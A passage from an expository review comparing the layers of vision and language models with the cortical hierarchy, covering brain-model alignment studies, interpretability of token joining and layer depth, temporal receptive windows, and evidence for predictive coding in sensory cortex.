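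### Two routes through the visual cortex

A network's layers form a single sequence, but the visual cortex may branch. *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) used fMRI data from eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs of natural scenes. For each brain region and each layer of 37 vision and language models, the study compared pairs of photographs in a table like those of Mahner and colleagues. It then correlated the tables instead of fitting a map.

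For the vision models, the best-matching layer became deeper from the back of the brain towards the front. Early visual areas matched the shallowest layers. A region on the side of the brain, which distinguished pictures of people and animals from other pictures, matched the deepest layers. A region on the underside, which represented the layout of scenes, matched layers at many depths about equally well. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla say that the mapping was "not one-to-one".

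They also linked brain regions with similar tables, and the strongest links formed two routes out of early visual cortex, one to each of these regions. They took the direction of each link from the depth of the best-matching model layer, so the directions are not independent evidence that the brain processes images in that order. The two routes reappeared in a second dataset of natural scenes but not in a third dataset of mostly single objects, so the split may depend on what people look at.

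Language models, which received captions instead of pictures, matched only the region that responded to people and animals, along with nearby cortex. The match was already present in the first layer and soon levelled off, with no progression from one area to the next. This is partly to be expected, because captions already name the objects that a vision model has to identify from pixels.

### Language: when layers match and where they match

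Language models can be tested more fairly with people listening to a story, because the brain and the model both process the words. Several fMRI studies had reported that deeper layers matched regions further from the auditory cortex. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) looked for an order in time instead of space. They reversed the linear map, predicting each layer's activity from the MEG signal at each moment before and after a word, and noted when the prediction was best.

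The correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match averaged 0.99 across nine models. It was lowest, at 0.85, in GPT-2 XL, the oldest of the nine. Untrained models did not show this ordering, but two models that do not rely purely on transformer layers did. The ordering also depended on model size and context length. In a family of models that differed only in size, the correlation was 0.44 for the smallest and 0.96 for the largest. In another model, it rose from 0.19 with one word at a time to 0.93 with a thousand words of context. These correlations show how consistently deeper layers have later best matches, but not how much later, and most were calculated from nine layers.

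Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used fMRI and reached a different conclusion. Participants heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The main model, a multilingual BERT, predicted activity in largely the same regions in all three languages, so the alignment is robust. But most pairs of layers predicted activity about equally well in most of the 416 regions. When the researchers resampled the participants, about nine regions in ten usually kept the same best layer, but the regions with the firmest layer preferences differed between languages. No language showed a progression in the best layer from sensory regions to higher ones.

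Similarity between the layers does not explain this result, because layers further apart had less similar activity. Yang and colleagues suggest that the layers share something relevant to brain activity, probably the meanings of individual words. FastText, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT. Context did contribute something, since in 46 regions BERT's last layer explained activity that its context-free input layer could not, while the reverse happened in none.

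The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Raugel and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | MEG | fMRI |
| Listeners | 3, for ten hours each | 112, for about an hour and a half each |
| Main models | Mostly models that read from left to right | BERT, which reads in both directions |
| Usual context | 50 words | One sentence, about 15 words |
| Order tested | When each layer matches best | Where each layer matches best |

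BERT's activity for a word depends on later words in the sentence, which the listener has not yet heard. Raugel and colleagues tested two such models and found a much weaker order in time. The order was also weaker with little context. Given these results, we would expect a weak order in the model and setting that Yang and colleagues mainly used.

That still leaves some of the disagreement, because Yang and colleagues repeated their layer comparison in English with two models that read from left to right. One of them, Mistral 7B, was also among the nine models in the MEG study. Its layers differed more than BERT's, but only in some regions and without a simple progression from lower to higher areas.

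The order of a model's layers can match the timing of brain activity without matching the arrangement of brain regions. Suppose that every language region passed through the same sequence of representations in the half second after each word. MEG would detect the sequence. The fMRI scanner took one image every two seconds, so it would blur the sequence, and every region would appear to match every layer about equally. The measurements are therefore compatible, but the interpretations conflict, because Raugel and colleagues treat the spatial match as increasingly established and infer that brains and language models share a "similar computational path". Yang and colleagues contradict the earlier fMRI studies more directly, though they point out that those studies defined hierarchy in different ways. Some compared only the input layer with one deeper layer, while others looked for the best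 layer in each region.

The null result from fMRI should be read with care, because the highest average score for any large brain network was a raw correlation of 0.038. Differences between layers would be hard to detect at that level, and averaging over whole regions could hide smaller ones. The short context may matter too. *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models that process video and sound together on film clips of 3 to 24 seconds. Clips of 3 to 6 seconds best predicted perceptual and early language regions in four viewers, while longer clips worked better for regions that integrate a story. The paper also reports a matching order of layers, so a spatial order may appear when a model has enough context to represent more than a sentence.

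### Which features match which regions

A layer's score does not show which of its features the brain shares. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) split the activity of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B into at least 16,000 features per layer. GPT-4 sorted the features into types, such as semantic and syntactic, and two people checked a sample. The team then used each type to predict fMRI recordings from eight people listening to stories.

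Prediction was best halfway through GPT-2 XL, at 0.304, and fell below 0.2 near both ends. In the best layer, semantic features alone reached 0.285, or 94 per cent of the full score, while an equal number of random features reached 0.198. The other features scored 0.189 on their own, or 62 per cent of the full score, so the types overlap in what they predict.

Before looking at the results, Guo and colleagues used three earlier lines of brain research to predict which kinds of meaning would match which regions. For example, they expected features for places to match the angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain, and features for emotion to match the front of the temporal lobe. They predicted matches for 10 of the 25 possible pairs of meaning and region. Seven pairs were statistically significant, and six of these were among the ten, where chance would give about three. The exact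 count is uncertain because the paper's description of the seven names eight pairs. Still, they made the prediction in advance, and it could have failed. But they based it on maps of word meaning in the brain rather than a theory of hierarchical recognition, and it predicted where in the brain the features would match, not what the model would contain.

An exploratory test concerned predictive coding. For each semantic feature f in layer l, the team fitted a line that predicted its activity from the most similar feature four layers earlier, and called what was left over a semantic prediction error:

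ε = f(l) − (αf(l − 4) + β)

Adding these errors to the semantic features raised the score from 0.285 to 0.303, but all the features together had scored 0.304 without the error terms. Guo and colleagues call the gain preliminary evidence that the brain also encodes unexpected meaning. The link to predictive coding is loose, because in that theory a higher level predicts a lower one, whereas here an earlier layer predicts a later one. The error is therefore mostly whatever the layers in between have added.

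### How deep is the cortex?

Matching layers to areas makes most sense if signals pass up through the areas one after another. Mototaka Suzuki, Cyriel Pennartz and Jaan Aru challenged that assumption in *How deep is the brain? The shallow brain hypothesis* (2023). They point out that every cortical area, low or high, exchanges signals directly with regions beneath the cortex. V1, for instance, sends signals straight to the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps direct the gaze, so it can influence behaviour without going through V4 and IT. Suzuki and colleagues propose that the cortical hierarchy works together with a massively parallel process, in which each area computes a good deal through its own local circuits and its loops with the thalamus. They argue that deep learning and predictive coding both leave out this parallel process.

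Several findings fit a shallower and more parallel cortex. Hilgetag and Goulas showed that counting connection steps from the retina gives a flat hierarchy. Yang and colleagues found that language models predicted activity in some regions beneath the cortex about as well as in the best-predicted cortical networks, although this does not show what those regions compute. In 2023 Ghislain St-Yves and colleagues trained networks directly on human brain activity from V1 to V4. A network with one shared sequence of layers learned a hierarchy, but a network with a separate branch for each area predicted the activity accurately without learning one, so predicting these areas does not require a hierarchy.

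Defenders of the hierarchy have good replies. When experimenters cool or remove V1 in monkeys, most neurons in V2 and IT stop responding to images, although some in the motion-sensitive area MT continue. The direct routes from beneath the cortex evidently cannot replace the path through V1. The hypothesis also keeps a hierarchy and adds to it, so it is compatible with network layers matching visual areas in order.

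Another reply is that a brain with few areas can still compute in many steps, because when the same areas exchange signals repeatedly, each exchange can act as another layer. Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio showed in 2016 that a very deep residual network can be rewritten as a shallow recurrent one that reuses its weights. If the brain works this way, a late layer may correspond to a later moment in the same area instead of a higher area. This would also explain how the layers of a language model could match the timing of brain activity without matching its location.

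### Order without a shared mechanism

In vision, the ordered match between layers and areas began as a specific prediction. HMAX matched each of its stages to a cortical area, and later networks could have matched the areas in a different order or not at all. Convolution built in some of the match, but training strengthened it, and transformers reached similar scores without convolution's constraints. The prediction for language was much vaguer, because none of the four cortical theories specified which layers should match which language areas.

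The rival account is that layers match areas because complex features have to be computed from simpler ones. Any system that starts with pixels and ends with objects will have simple features early and complex ones late, and researchers have also found this order without using brain data. If V1 represents simple features and IT complex ones, the layers will line up with the areas regardless of the computations in between, as they did in the squared-sum example. This account also explains why HMAX, whose mechanism came from the cortex, predicted IT less well than networks that engineers had simply trained to name objects.

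The plateau in the scaling studies is also consistent with the rival account, though it does not prove it. Two systems that share a progression from simple to complex would become more alike only up to a point, however much the artificial one was trained. Noisy recordings or too little data to fit the linear map could also limit the scores.

Swapping activity, as Sexton and Love did, is a stricter test because it requires activity from an intermediate stage of the brain to work inside the network. In the squared-sum example, no linear map could turn the brain's a + b into the a², ab and b² that the network's last stage needs, so the swap would fail despite perfect encoding scores. When Sexton and Love used real brain activity, the swap worked best in the later layers for every region, so the best-matching layers no longer progressed from early to late between V1 and IT.

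## What successive layers do in language models

Kurzweil's account of reading starts with pen strokes and continues through letters and words to ideas such as irony, with each level built from the one below. Language models allow a test of this claim without brain recordings. The test can't start with strokes, because a model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and the entry for a fragment such as "appiness" doesn't spell out its letters. The first step a model could share with Kurzweil's reader is therefore combining fragments into words.

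### Joining the pieces of a word

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a model might receive as "un", "h" and "appiness". A transformer keeps a separate residual stream for each token, and each layer adds to it in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. In most language models, information flows only from left to right, so "appiness" is the first position where the model can combine all three pieces into the whole word.

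To test whether a language model combines a word's tokens into a representation of the whole word, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that told the model to repeat a word. If the model then wrote out every token, that single vector must have represented the whole word. In Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, this worked for up to 64 per cent of words when the vectors came from layers 5 to 7. For 23 per cent of words, it didn't work with a vector from any layer.

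They also split words that normally form a single token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". By layer 15, the vector at the last fragment was closer to the original word than to any other vocabulary entry in over 80 per cent of cases. The match got worse in later layers, possibly because the stream was shifting towards predicting the next token.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, identified which components join the fragments of a split word. When they fed Llama 2 the word "poor" as "po" and "or", the activity in its late layers closely resembled its activity for the intact word. When they fed it "error" as "err" and "or", the activity did not closely resemble that for the intact word. Both words end in the same fragment, so the difference must come from the first one. They then copied the output of the second layer's attention step from the "poor" run into the "error"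 run. Across about 6,400 such pairs, this moved the late-layer activity 53 per cent of the way towards the word from the successful run.

They then used pairs that share the first fragment, such as "folder" and "food". Copying the attention output now achieved only 1 per cent, but copying the feed-forward output achieved 53 per cent. So attention carries a signal from the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward network combines it with the later one. When Busigin and Pinter gradually turned up the feed-forward output, the match with the intact word improved smoothly. This is evidence against Kaplan and colleagues' suggestion that the feed-forward layers look the word up in a kind of internal lexicon, since a lookup would be expected to produce a sudden step when the word was found. Twelve models from eight families joined the fragments in the first 6 to 30 per cent of their layers.

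This is a real case of wholes built from parts. Kurzweil made his claim before the finding, and a model could have worked without a single vector for the whole word. The architecture didn't guarantee this result, since attention can combine any tokens. But the useful parts are not the ones a theory of reading would predict. Llama 2 handles "advanced" well when it is split into "ad" and "vanced". When the word is split more sensibly into "advance" and "d", the model predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

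A rival explanation for why models join tokens into words doesn't depend on the brain. The software that splits text into tokens often splits words in awkward places, and a model can't predict what follows "unhappiness" very well from "appiness" alone. Training would therefore favor models that put the pieces back together.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Once the stream at "appiness" represents the whole word, it also has to yield a prediction of the next token, which might be "with". Researchers can follow that prediction as it forms. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own output step to the vector h after layer l:

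p = softmax(W · Norm(h))

Norm rescales the vector. The matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying by it gives each token a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After the last layer, these steps produce the model's output, so applying them after an earlier layer is equivalent to skipping the remaining layers.

To simplify by leaving out the rescaling, suppose only three tokens could follow "her unhappiness". After an early layer, "the" scores 2, while "with" and "grew" score 0, so their probabilities are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the later layers add −1, 3 and 1 to these scores, the final scores are 1, 3 and 1, and "with" has a probability of about 0.79.

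Early layers may store information in a form that the output step can't use. The tuned lens corrects for this by replacing h with Ah + b, where the matrix A and offsets b are trained separately for each layer so that the result resembles the final prediction. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, prefer the plain version because they want to know how close a layer is to an answer, not what later layers could compute from it. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, prefer the tuned version because it is more reliable in early layers.

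Gupta and colleagues describe early layers of language models as making initial predictions that later layers refine. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens, such as "the", made up over 75 per cent of the top predictions after the first layer but only about a third of the final ones. About 80 per cent of those early predictions changed by the final layer.

But a tuned lens learns to imitate the final output. If a layer contains almost no information about the next token, the best imitation is to favour common tokens, and the offsets b alone can do that. Gupta and colleagues ran checks on the lens and concluded that their results reflect what the layers contain. Even so, "guess" may be too strong a word when a layer doesn't yet have much information about the next token.

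### Abstract in the middle, specific at the end

Gupta and colleagues have better evidence for a later change, because it doesn't depend on a lens. They gave Pythia multiple-choice questions with the options A to D and replaced its activity at one layer with activity from a different task, labeling a text as positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter when they replaced the activity at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so at a later layer. The stream therefore comes to specify the kind of answer around the middle of the network, and later layers determine which option the model gives.

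Curth and colleagues summarise a similar sequence that Vedang Lad and colleagues proposed in 2024. Early layers join fragments, and the next ones build features. Later layers turn those features into candidates for the next token, and the last ones suppress whatever doesn't fit. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) places the most abstract content in the middle layers, which represent rules in a form that stays the same when the vocabulary changes. The outer layers mostly preserve and pass on information.

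For "unhappiness", the residual stream would first represent a fragment of the word, then the whole word, then its meaning in the sentence, and finally the predicted next word, "with". The last step doesn't fit Kurzweil's account, in which processing ascends from words to ideas, because the representation becomes less abstract again.

The training task requires a language model to produce a specific token at the end, so any abstract content has to become specific again. A defender of the cortical theories could argue that the second half of the model perhaps corresponds to the downward path in Hawkins's hierarchy. This explanation is much more complicated, and someone would have to know the result before choosing it. Also, the same areas of cortex take part in both directions, whereas a transformer uses different layers.

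### Do harder problems use deeper layers?

If each layer builds on the one below, removing a layer should disrupt all the layers above it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, usually with ten school maths problems. They made the model skip one layer and measured how much each later layer's addition to the residual stream changed:

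‖(change without skipping) − (change with skipping)‖ / ‖change without skipping‖

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model affected the layers after it strongly, and much more than skipping one in the second half. Yet the later layers were just as important for predicting the current token. They seem to adjust the stream without building on one another's results. Logit lens results are consistent with this, because the predictions start to approach the final ones at about the midpoint.

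Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only while the model processed earlier tokens, and measured the effect on later tokens. For most layers in the second half of the model, the effect was small. If those layers had been computing intermediate results for use at later tokens, skipping them should have had a noticeable effect.

Chained addition gives a more direct test because the second step needs the result of the first, and a transformer can only use that result in a later layer. The numbers for later steps should therefore matter until deeper in the network. Csordás and colleagues tested when each number stopped mattering by replacing the vector at its position with an average one at different layers. In the example they show, all the numbers stopped mattering together, at about the middle of the model.

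They also gave each layer a weight e according to its influence on later tokens, and calculated the average depth of the influential layers:

depth score = Σ(l × e) / Σe

The score didn't rise for harder maths problems or for questions that required more steps of reasoning. The samples were small, with 20 examples at each level of difficulty.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated much of this on Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and also tested versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning. One measure was the layer at which the network stops erasing features and starts strengthening them. In a 64-layer model, this was layer 43 for everyday situations and competition maths, and layer 46 for school maths. The reasoning versions had no greater effective depth. Hu and colleagues attribute these versions'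 better reasoning to the longer text they write, because each written step can serve as input for the next.

They acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable. One measure placed the change at layer 20 for everyday situations and layer 1 for school maths in the smallest reasoning model, which is hard to believe.

Curth and colleagues found some adaptation with a more controlled test. They wrote stories such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", followed by "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The model only has to add "daughter", so it can't spread the computation over several written tokens. The longest stories in the main test linked ten relationships. In several of the larger models, which went up to 14 billion parameters, correct answers to short stories began to appear several layers before correct answers to long ones. Most of the smaller models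 showed little difference.

The earlier studies averaged over many answer tokens, which Curth and colleagues suggest could have hidden the effect. An easy word in the answer to a hard problem may need little computation. Gupta and colleagues found that function words and punctuation became the model's top prediction in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. When the answer to a factual question was several tokens long, as in "New York City", the first token needed the most layers to become the top prediction.

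*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in reasoning models with up to 120 billion parameters. The researchers counted the tokens whose predictions did not come close to their final form until roughly the last 15 per cent of layers. In their example answer, words such as "and" settled early, while the results of calculations settled late. Answers with a larger share of late-settling tokens tended to be more accurate (average correlation 0.69).

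The correlations behind that average range from −0.66 to 0.98, and each is based on only five groups of answers. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) also objects that the measure flags a large share of tokens. In any case, a late change in the prediction doesn't mean that late layers have built larger patterns, since Csordás and colleagues would also expect late layers to change the prediction.

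Late layers do more than refine what earlier layers computed. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers and found that the middle and deep ones were essential for reasoning and for writing text, although the result depended heavily on the model, the task and the measure. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) suggests that, in Qwen3 models, later layers control the course of the reasoning while somewhat earlier ones handle its content.

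Cortical theories predict that each stage builds on the last. This could be false of a language model, because although engineers fix the order of the layers, a layer doesn't have to use what the previous one added to the residual stream. The prediction holds fairly well for the first half of Llama 3.1's layers and poorly for the second half.

The failure may result more from how the models were trained than from the transformer architecture. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths alone, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, harder stories took more layers, but the models lost their general ability with language. A model of ordinary text has to assign a probability to every possible next token, and that task alone may use half its layers.

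### Longer stretches of text in later layers

Hierarchy in time fares better. In *Topographic mapping of a hierarchy of temporal receptive windows*, Lerner, Honey and colleagues define a temporal receptive window as the length of time before a response during which incoming information can affect it. An earlier paper, *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008), compared brain responses to intact films with responses to films played backwards or in shuffled pieces. Responses in some regions depended on about 12 seconds of preceding material, and in others on about 36. Lerner and colleagues did the same with a spoken story. Early auditory areas responded much the same even when the words were out of order, while some higher areas needed whole paragraphs intact.

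Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured similar windows in language models. They replaced one word in a passage and recorded how much each unit's activity changed at that word and at every later one. The effect at a distance of Δ words, as a fraction of the effect at the replaced word itself, was close to

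c(Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c)e^(−bΔ)

The first part is a power law with a long tail, and the second is an exponential that dies away quickly. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the typical weight c on the long tail rose from 0.11 in the first layer to 0.27 in the eleventh. Both parts also decayed more slowly in later layers. At each layer's typical value of b, the exponential part falls to about 1 per cent after one word in layer 2, but only to about half in layer 6. At each layer's typical value of a, the power-law part falls to about 10 per cent after nine words in layer 3, but only to 31 per cent in layer 12.

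Later layers also followed sentence boundaries. Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five unrelated 12-word sentences and removed the punctuation. In later layers, replacing a word had less effect across a sentence boundary than at the same distance within a sentence. They found the same effect at noun phrase boundaries. In two other models, they also found that windows grew and that sentence boundaries had this effect.

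Paragraph boundaries had no extra effect, though one would be expected if the hierarchy continued from sentences to larger units. However, ChatGPT wrote the test paragraphs, and the topic didn't always change between them. The early layers also use more than local context. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* reports that six of the first layer's attention heads collect information from roughly the previous 50 tokens, giving less weight to more distant ones. They record approximately which tokens occurred, but not their order.

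The cortical finding came first, and the test could easily have failed, because a transformer's attention can reach any earlier word from the first layer on. In an untrained GPT-2, the windows did not grow with depth, so the growth came from training. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) also found that higher layers held context for longer in LSTMs, an older kind of network that carries a memory from one word to the next.

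But the rival account is also strong here. Nearby words are usually more useful than distant ones for predicting the next word, so training should make early layers favour them. If the first layer reaches back five words and the second reaches back five more, the second layer's activity reflects ten words. Windows would then grow with depth in almost any multilayer network trained on text.

The match is also looser than it looks. Hawkins predicted that activity changes more slowly at higher levels, but sensitivity to distant words doesn't establish this, because a unit can have it and still change completely at every new word. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (2026) found steadier activity in deeper layers, but in a small network built under biological constraints. *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information within constrained temporal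 windows* reports that windows in ferrets are longer in higher auditory regions but keep the same length when the context or the rate of information changes. That resembles the fixed windows of GPT-2's early layers more than the flexible windows of its later ones, though brain areas that process language might behave differently.

### General and specific concepts

The remaining kind of hierarchy is categories within categories, such as dogs within mammals within animals. Kiho Park and colleagues looked for such hierarchies in 2024, using hundreds of related concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. In the models they tested, the direction for a broad category was roughly at right angles to the direction that separates a narrower category from it. For example, the direction for "animal" was roughly at right angles to the one from "animal" to "mammal". But directions in a space with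 thousands of dimensions are often nearly at right angles by chance, and Satvik Golechha and colleagues later found similar geometry in controls without a real hierarchy. Park and colleagues also used the vectors for the model's output vocabulary, so their results don't show which layers represent broad concepts.

Sparse autoencoders produce another kind of tree, in which one feature often splits into several narrower ones when researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activity. In 2024 Anthropic trained three dictionaries on a single middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest, with about a million features, had one for San Francisco. The next had two, and the largest, with about 34 million, had eleven. The narrower features therefore came from enlarging the dictionary, not from moving to a different layer.

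The penalty on activity can also damage the tree through feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. They found a feature that was active on words beginning with "s" but not on "short", because a feature for the word "short" also covered its first letter. Training encourages this because it lowers the penalty. Let g be the direction for "begins with s" and s the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activity for "short" is g + s. Two separate features reproduce it with an activity of 1 each, so the penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing along (g + s)/√2 reproduces it equally well with an activity of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The general feature is then inactive on "short", although the model still represents the first letter.

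A researcher who reads the dictionary literally would conclude that the model has a category of words beginning with "s" that excludes "short". In 2025 Bart Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption by training nested dictionaries, in which a small first group of features must reconstruct the activity on its own and tends to learn general features. The method may well recover the model's concepts more faithfully, but it also builds a general-to-specific order into the search.

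There is little evidence that general concepts belong in later layers. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. Features shared by the three languages were most common in the middle layers, while features specific to one language were more common near the beginning and end. Other studies have also found that abstraction rises and then falls across layers. This pattern is expected in this task because both the input and the output are in a particular language.

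Nested categories give the cortical theories the least support. The theories came first, but their testable version, in which concepts become steadily broader with depth, doesn't fit the evidence. Category trees within a single layer fit better, but they depend on the size of the dictionary and how it was trained. A model could also learn a tree of animal categories solely from the overlapping ways people write about dogs, mammals and animals.

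## Prediction as a training goal and prediction error as a signal

A language model's last layers finalize its prediction of the next token, and many neuroscientists believe that the cortex predicts its input too. But "the brain predicts" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the brain learns by adjusting its connections in ways that make its predictions more accurate. A stronger claim is that neural activity carries expectations, so someone recording from the brain could tell what input it is likely to receive next. The strongest is that forward connections carry only prediction errors, because feedback from higher areas has already cancelled the input they predicted.

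A weather service that learns from its mistakes and keeps a current forecast fits the two milder claims. It would fit the strongest only if its weather stations reported just the difference from the forecast instead of temperatures. Similarly, evidence that the brain has expectations supports predictive processing in general but doesn't favor predictive coding over other versions of it.

### How errors correct an estimate

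Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard gave predictive coding its standard mathematical form in 1999, in a model of visual cortex. The input x is a patch of an image. A higher level holds an estimate r of what caused the input, and feedback weights U turn this estimate into a prediction, Ur. The error is

e = x − Ur

and the higher level uses it to correct the estimate:

r ← r + kUᵀe

Here k sets the size of the step, and Uᵀ is the same set of weights applied in the opposite direction. A small step of this kind always reduces the squared error, unless the estimate is already as good as it can be. With single numbers instead of lists, let x = 6, U = 2 and k = 0.1, and let the estimate start at 1:

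| Round | Estimate r | Prediction 2r | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 1.44 |

Each round removes 40 per cent of the remaining error, so r approaches 3 and the forward signal approaches zero, even though the input is still 6. Learning uses the same error to change U more slowly, so that the first prediction for similar images is better later.

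Suppose a third level predicts that r is 2, and the middle level weights the two errors equally. The estimate of r then settles at 2.8, leaving an error of 0.4 in the input and an error of 0.8 that the middle level sends upward. Theorists call the weight on an error its precision. If the input is more reliable, so its error gets four times the weight of the other, the estimate settles at about 2.94.

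In Rao and Ballard's model, the higher level predicts parts of a still image from their surroundings, and nothing in these equations refers to the future. After training on photographs, the model's error units responded less to a long bar than to a short one, as some V1 neurons do, because the rest of a long bar makes its middle predictable.

An error can also be negative. If r were 4, the prediction would be 8 and the error −2. A neuron's firing rate can't be negative, so some versions of the theory assign positive and negative errors to separate groups of neurons.

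### Errors and predictions in the laminae

Forward connections start mostly in the upper laminae and feedback connections mostly in the deep ones. The most common proposal is therefore that excitatory neurons in the upper laminae signal errors and those in the deep laminae signal predictions. Some researchers add that errors travel with fast gamma rhythms and predictions with slower alpha and beta rhythms.

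The equations don't require this arrangement. As Sprevak (2021) explains in *Predictive coding IV*, Michael Spratling drew the boundaries between levels differently, so that each level contains both the errors in the activity of the level below and the estimate that corrects them. The algorithm is the same, but predictions now travel forward and errors travel backward. The direction errors travel in cortex therefore tests the algorithm only if we also assume where one level ends and the next begins. Sprevak also found the evidence for separate error and prediction laminae inconclusive.

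### Separating surprise from fatigue

For decades, the standard evidence for prediction errors came from oddball experiments. If an experimenter plays the tones AAAB, neurons in auditory cortex respond strongly to B. This could be a prediction error, but neurons also adapt, responding less when the same stimulus repeats, so the response to B may be strong because the neurons that respond most to B have not adapted.

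*Predictive coding* (Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos, 2025) reviews experiments that separate the two explanations. The experimenter plays the tones AAAB until the subject expects the change at the end, and then occasionally plays AAAA. The last A is called a global oddball because it breaks the wider pattern, even though it repeats the tone before it. The B in AAAB is a local oddball.

| Last tone | Response if neurons only adapt | Response if neurons signal errors in the wider pattern |
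|---|---|---|
| B in the usual AAAB | Strong | Weak |
| A in the rare AAAA | Weak | Strong |

Brain scans and electrical recordings of whole regions showed responses to both kinds of oddball, even in early sensory areas. But when researchers recorded individual neurons in macaques, those in a mid-level auditory area and in part of the prefrontal cortex fired strongly to local oddballs, and neither population as a whole fired more to global ones. Individual neurons in V1 and V4 fired equally to an image whether it appeared in its expected place in a sequence or an unexpected one, once the researchers had allowed for adaptation.

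Gabhart and colleagues suggest that the methods disagree because scans and region-wide electrical signals partly reflect the input that an area receives, including feedback, whereas firing is the area's output. About 2 per cent of prefrontal neurons did respond to global oddballs in one study, and 9 per cent in another. The researchers could also tell from the prefrontal neurons' collective firing whether a global oddball had occurred, but only while the monkeys were awake. Responses to local oddballs persisted under anaesthesia, when the prefrontal cortex was nearly silent, so they evidently don't need predictions from it.

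The monkeys had no task in these experiments, so they may not have been paying attention, and predictive coding allows the brain to give an error little weight. Gabhart and colleagues reply that the prefrontal cortex had registered the pattern anyway, and that attention usually changes firing in early visual areas by only 5 to 23 per cent. The reply is reasonable but not decisive, because nobody has shown that attention affects error signals by the same amount as ordinary responses.

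Gabhart and colleagues prefer a theory they call predictive routing, in which higher areas use alpha and beta rhythms to dampen the pathways for expected input. Unexpected input arrives through undampened pathways and so produces a larger response, without any neuron subtracting a prediction from it. André Bastos, one of the three researchers, helped develop the standard laminar version of predictive coding in 2012 and has since changed his mind.

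Bastos's group also tried to measure opinion across the field by having ten language models score how far 31 publications agreed with three hypotheses (Nejat, Maier and colleagues, 2026, *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*). For the claim that errors travel forward, the average score was 0.51 for local oddballs and 0.16 lower for global ones. Some of the publications are influential theoretical papers, so the scores partly reflect theorists' arguments rather than experimental findings.

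### What sensory cortex does with expected input

Other experiments test the suppression itself. In *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking*, researchers used light to identify and manipulate inhibitory neurons in mice and monkeys and found no evidence that these neurons subtract predictions. More than half of all neurons responded to highly predictable local oddballs. The prediction errors that did appear had the signature of feedback, whereas in Rao and Ballard's version errors travel forward.

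*Global context rapidly shapes sensory responses in V1* reports more mixed evidence from mouse V1. When B reliably ended a sequence, neurons gave no extra response to it but responded strongly to an unexpected C. This difference depended on a higher area that sends feedback to V1. Both findings fit predictive coding. But the response to the predictable B was no smaller than the response to B in a neutral context, which suggests that feedback amplifies surprising input instead of suppressing expected input.

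Omitted sounds are a useful test of prediction because a missing sound can't stimulate neurons that haven't adapted to earlier sounds. In *The representation of omitted sounds in the mouse auditory cortex* (2026), neurons responded when an expected sound was omitted, and the response was locked to the time at which the sound should have started. This is good evidence that the cortex represents expectations. But the responses came from a higher auditory area, so they don't establish that early areas send prediction errors forward.

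*Feature-specific predictive processing* reports scans in which activity throughout the visual pathway, including V1, rose with surprise about complex features but not simple ones. This also seems to conflict with the idea that V1 compares its simple features with predictions from higher areas, because V1 should then respond most to surprising edges and textures. Feedback from higher areas could explain the result, but then the signal in V1 isn't an error that V1 computed itself.

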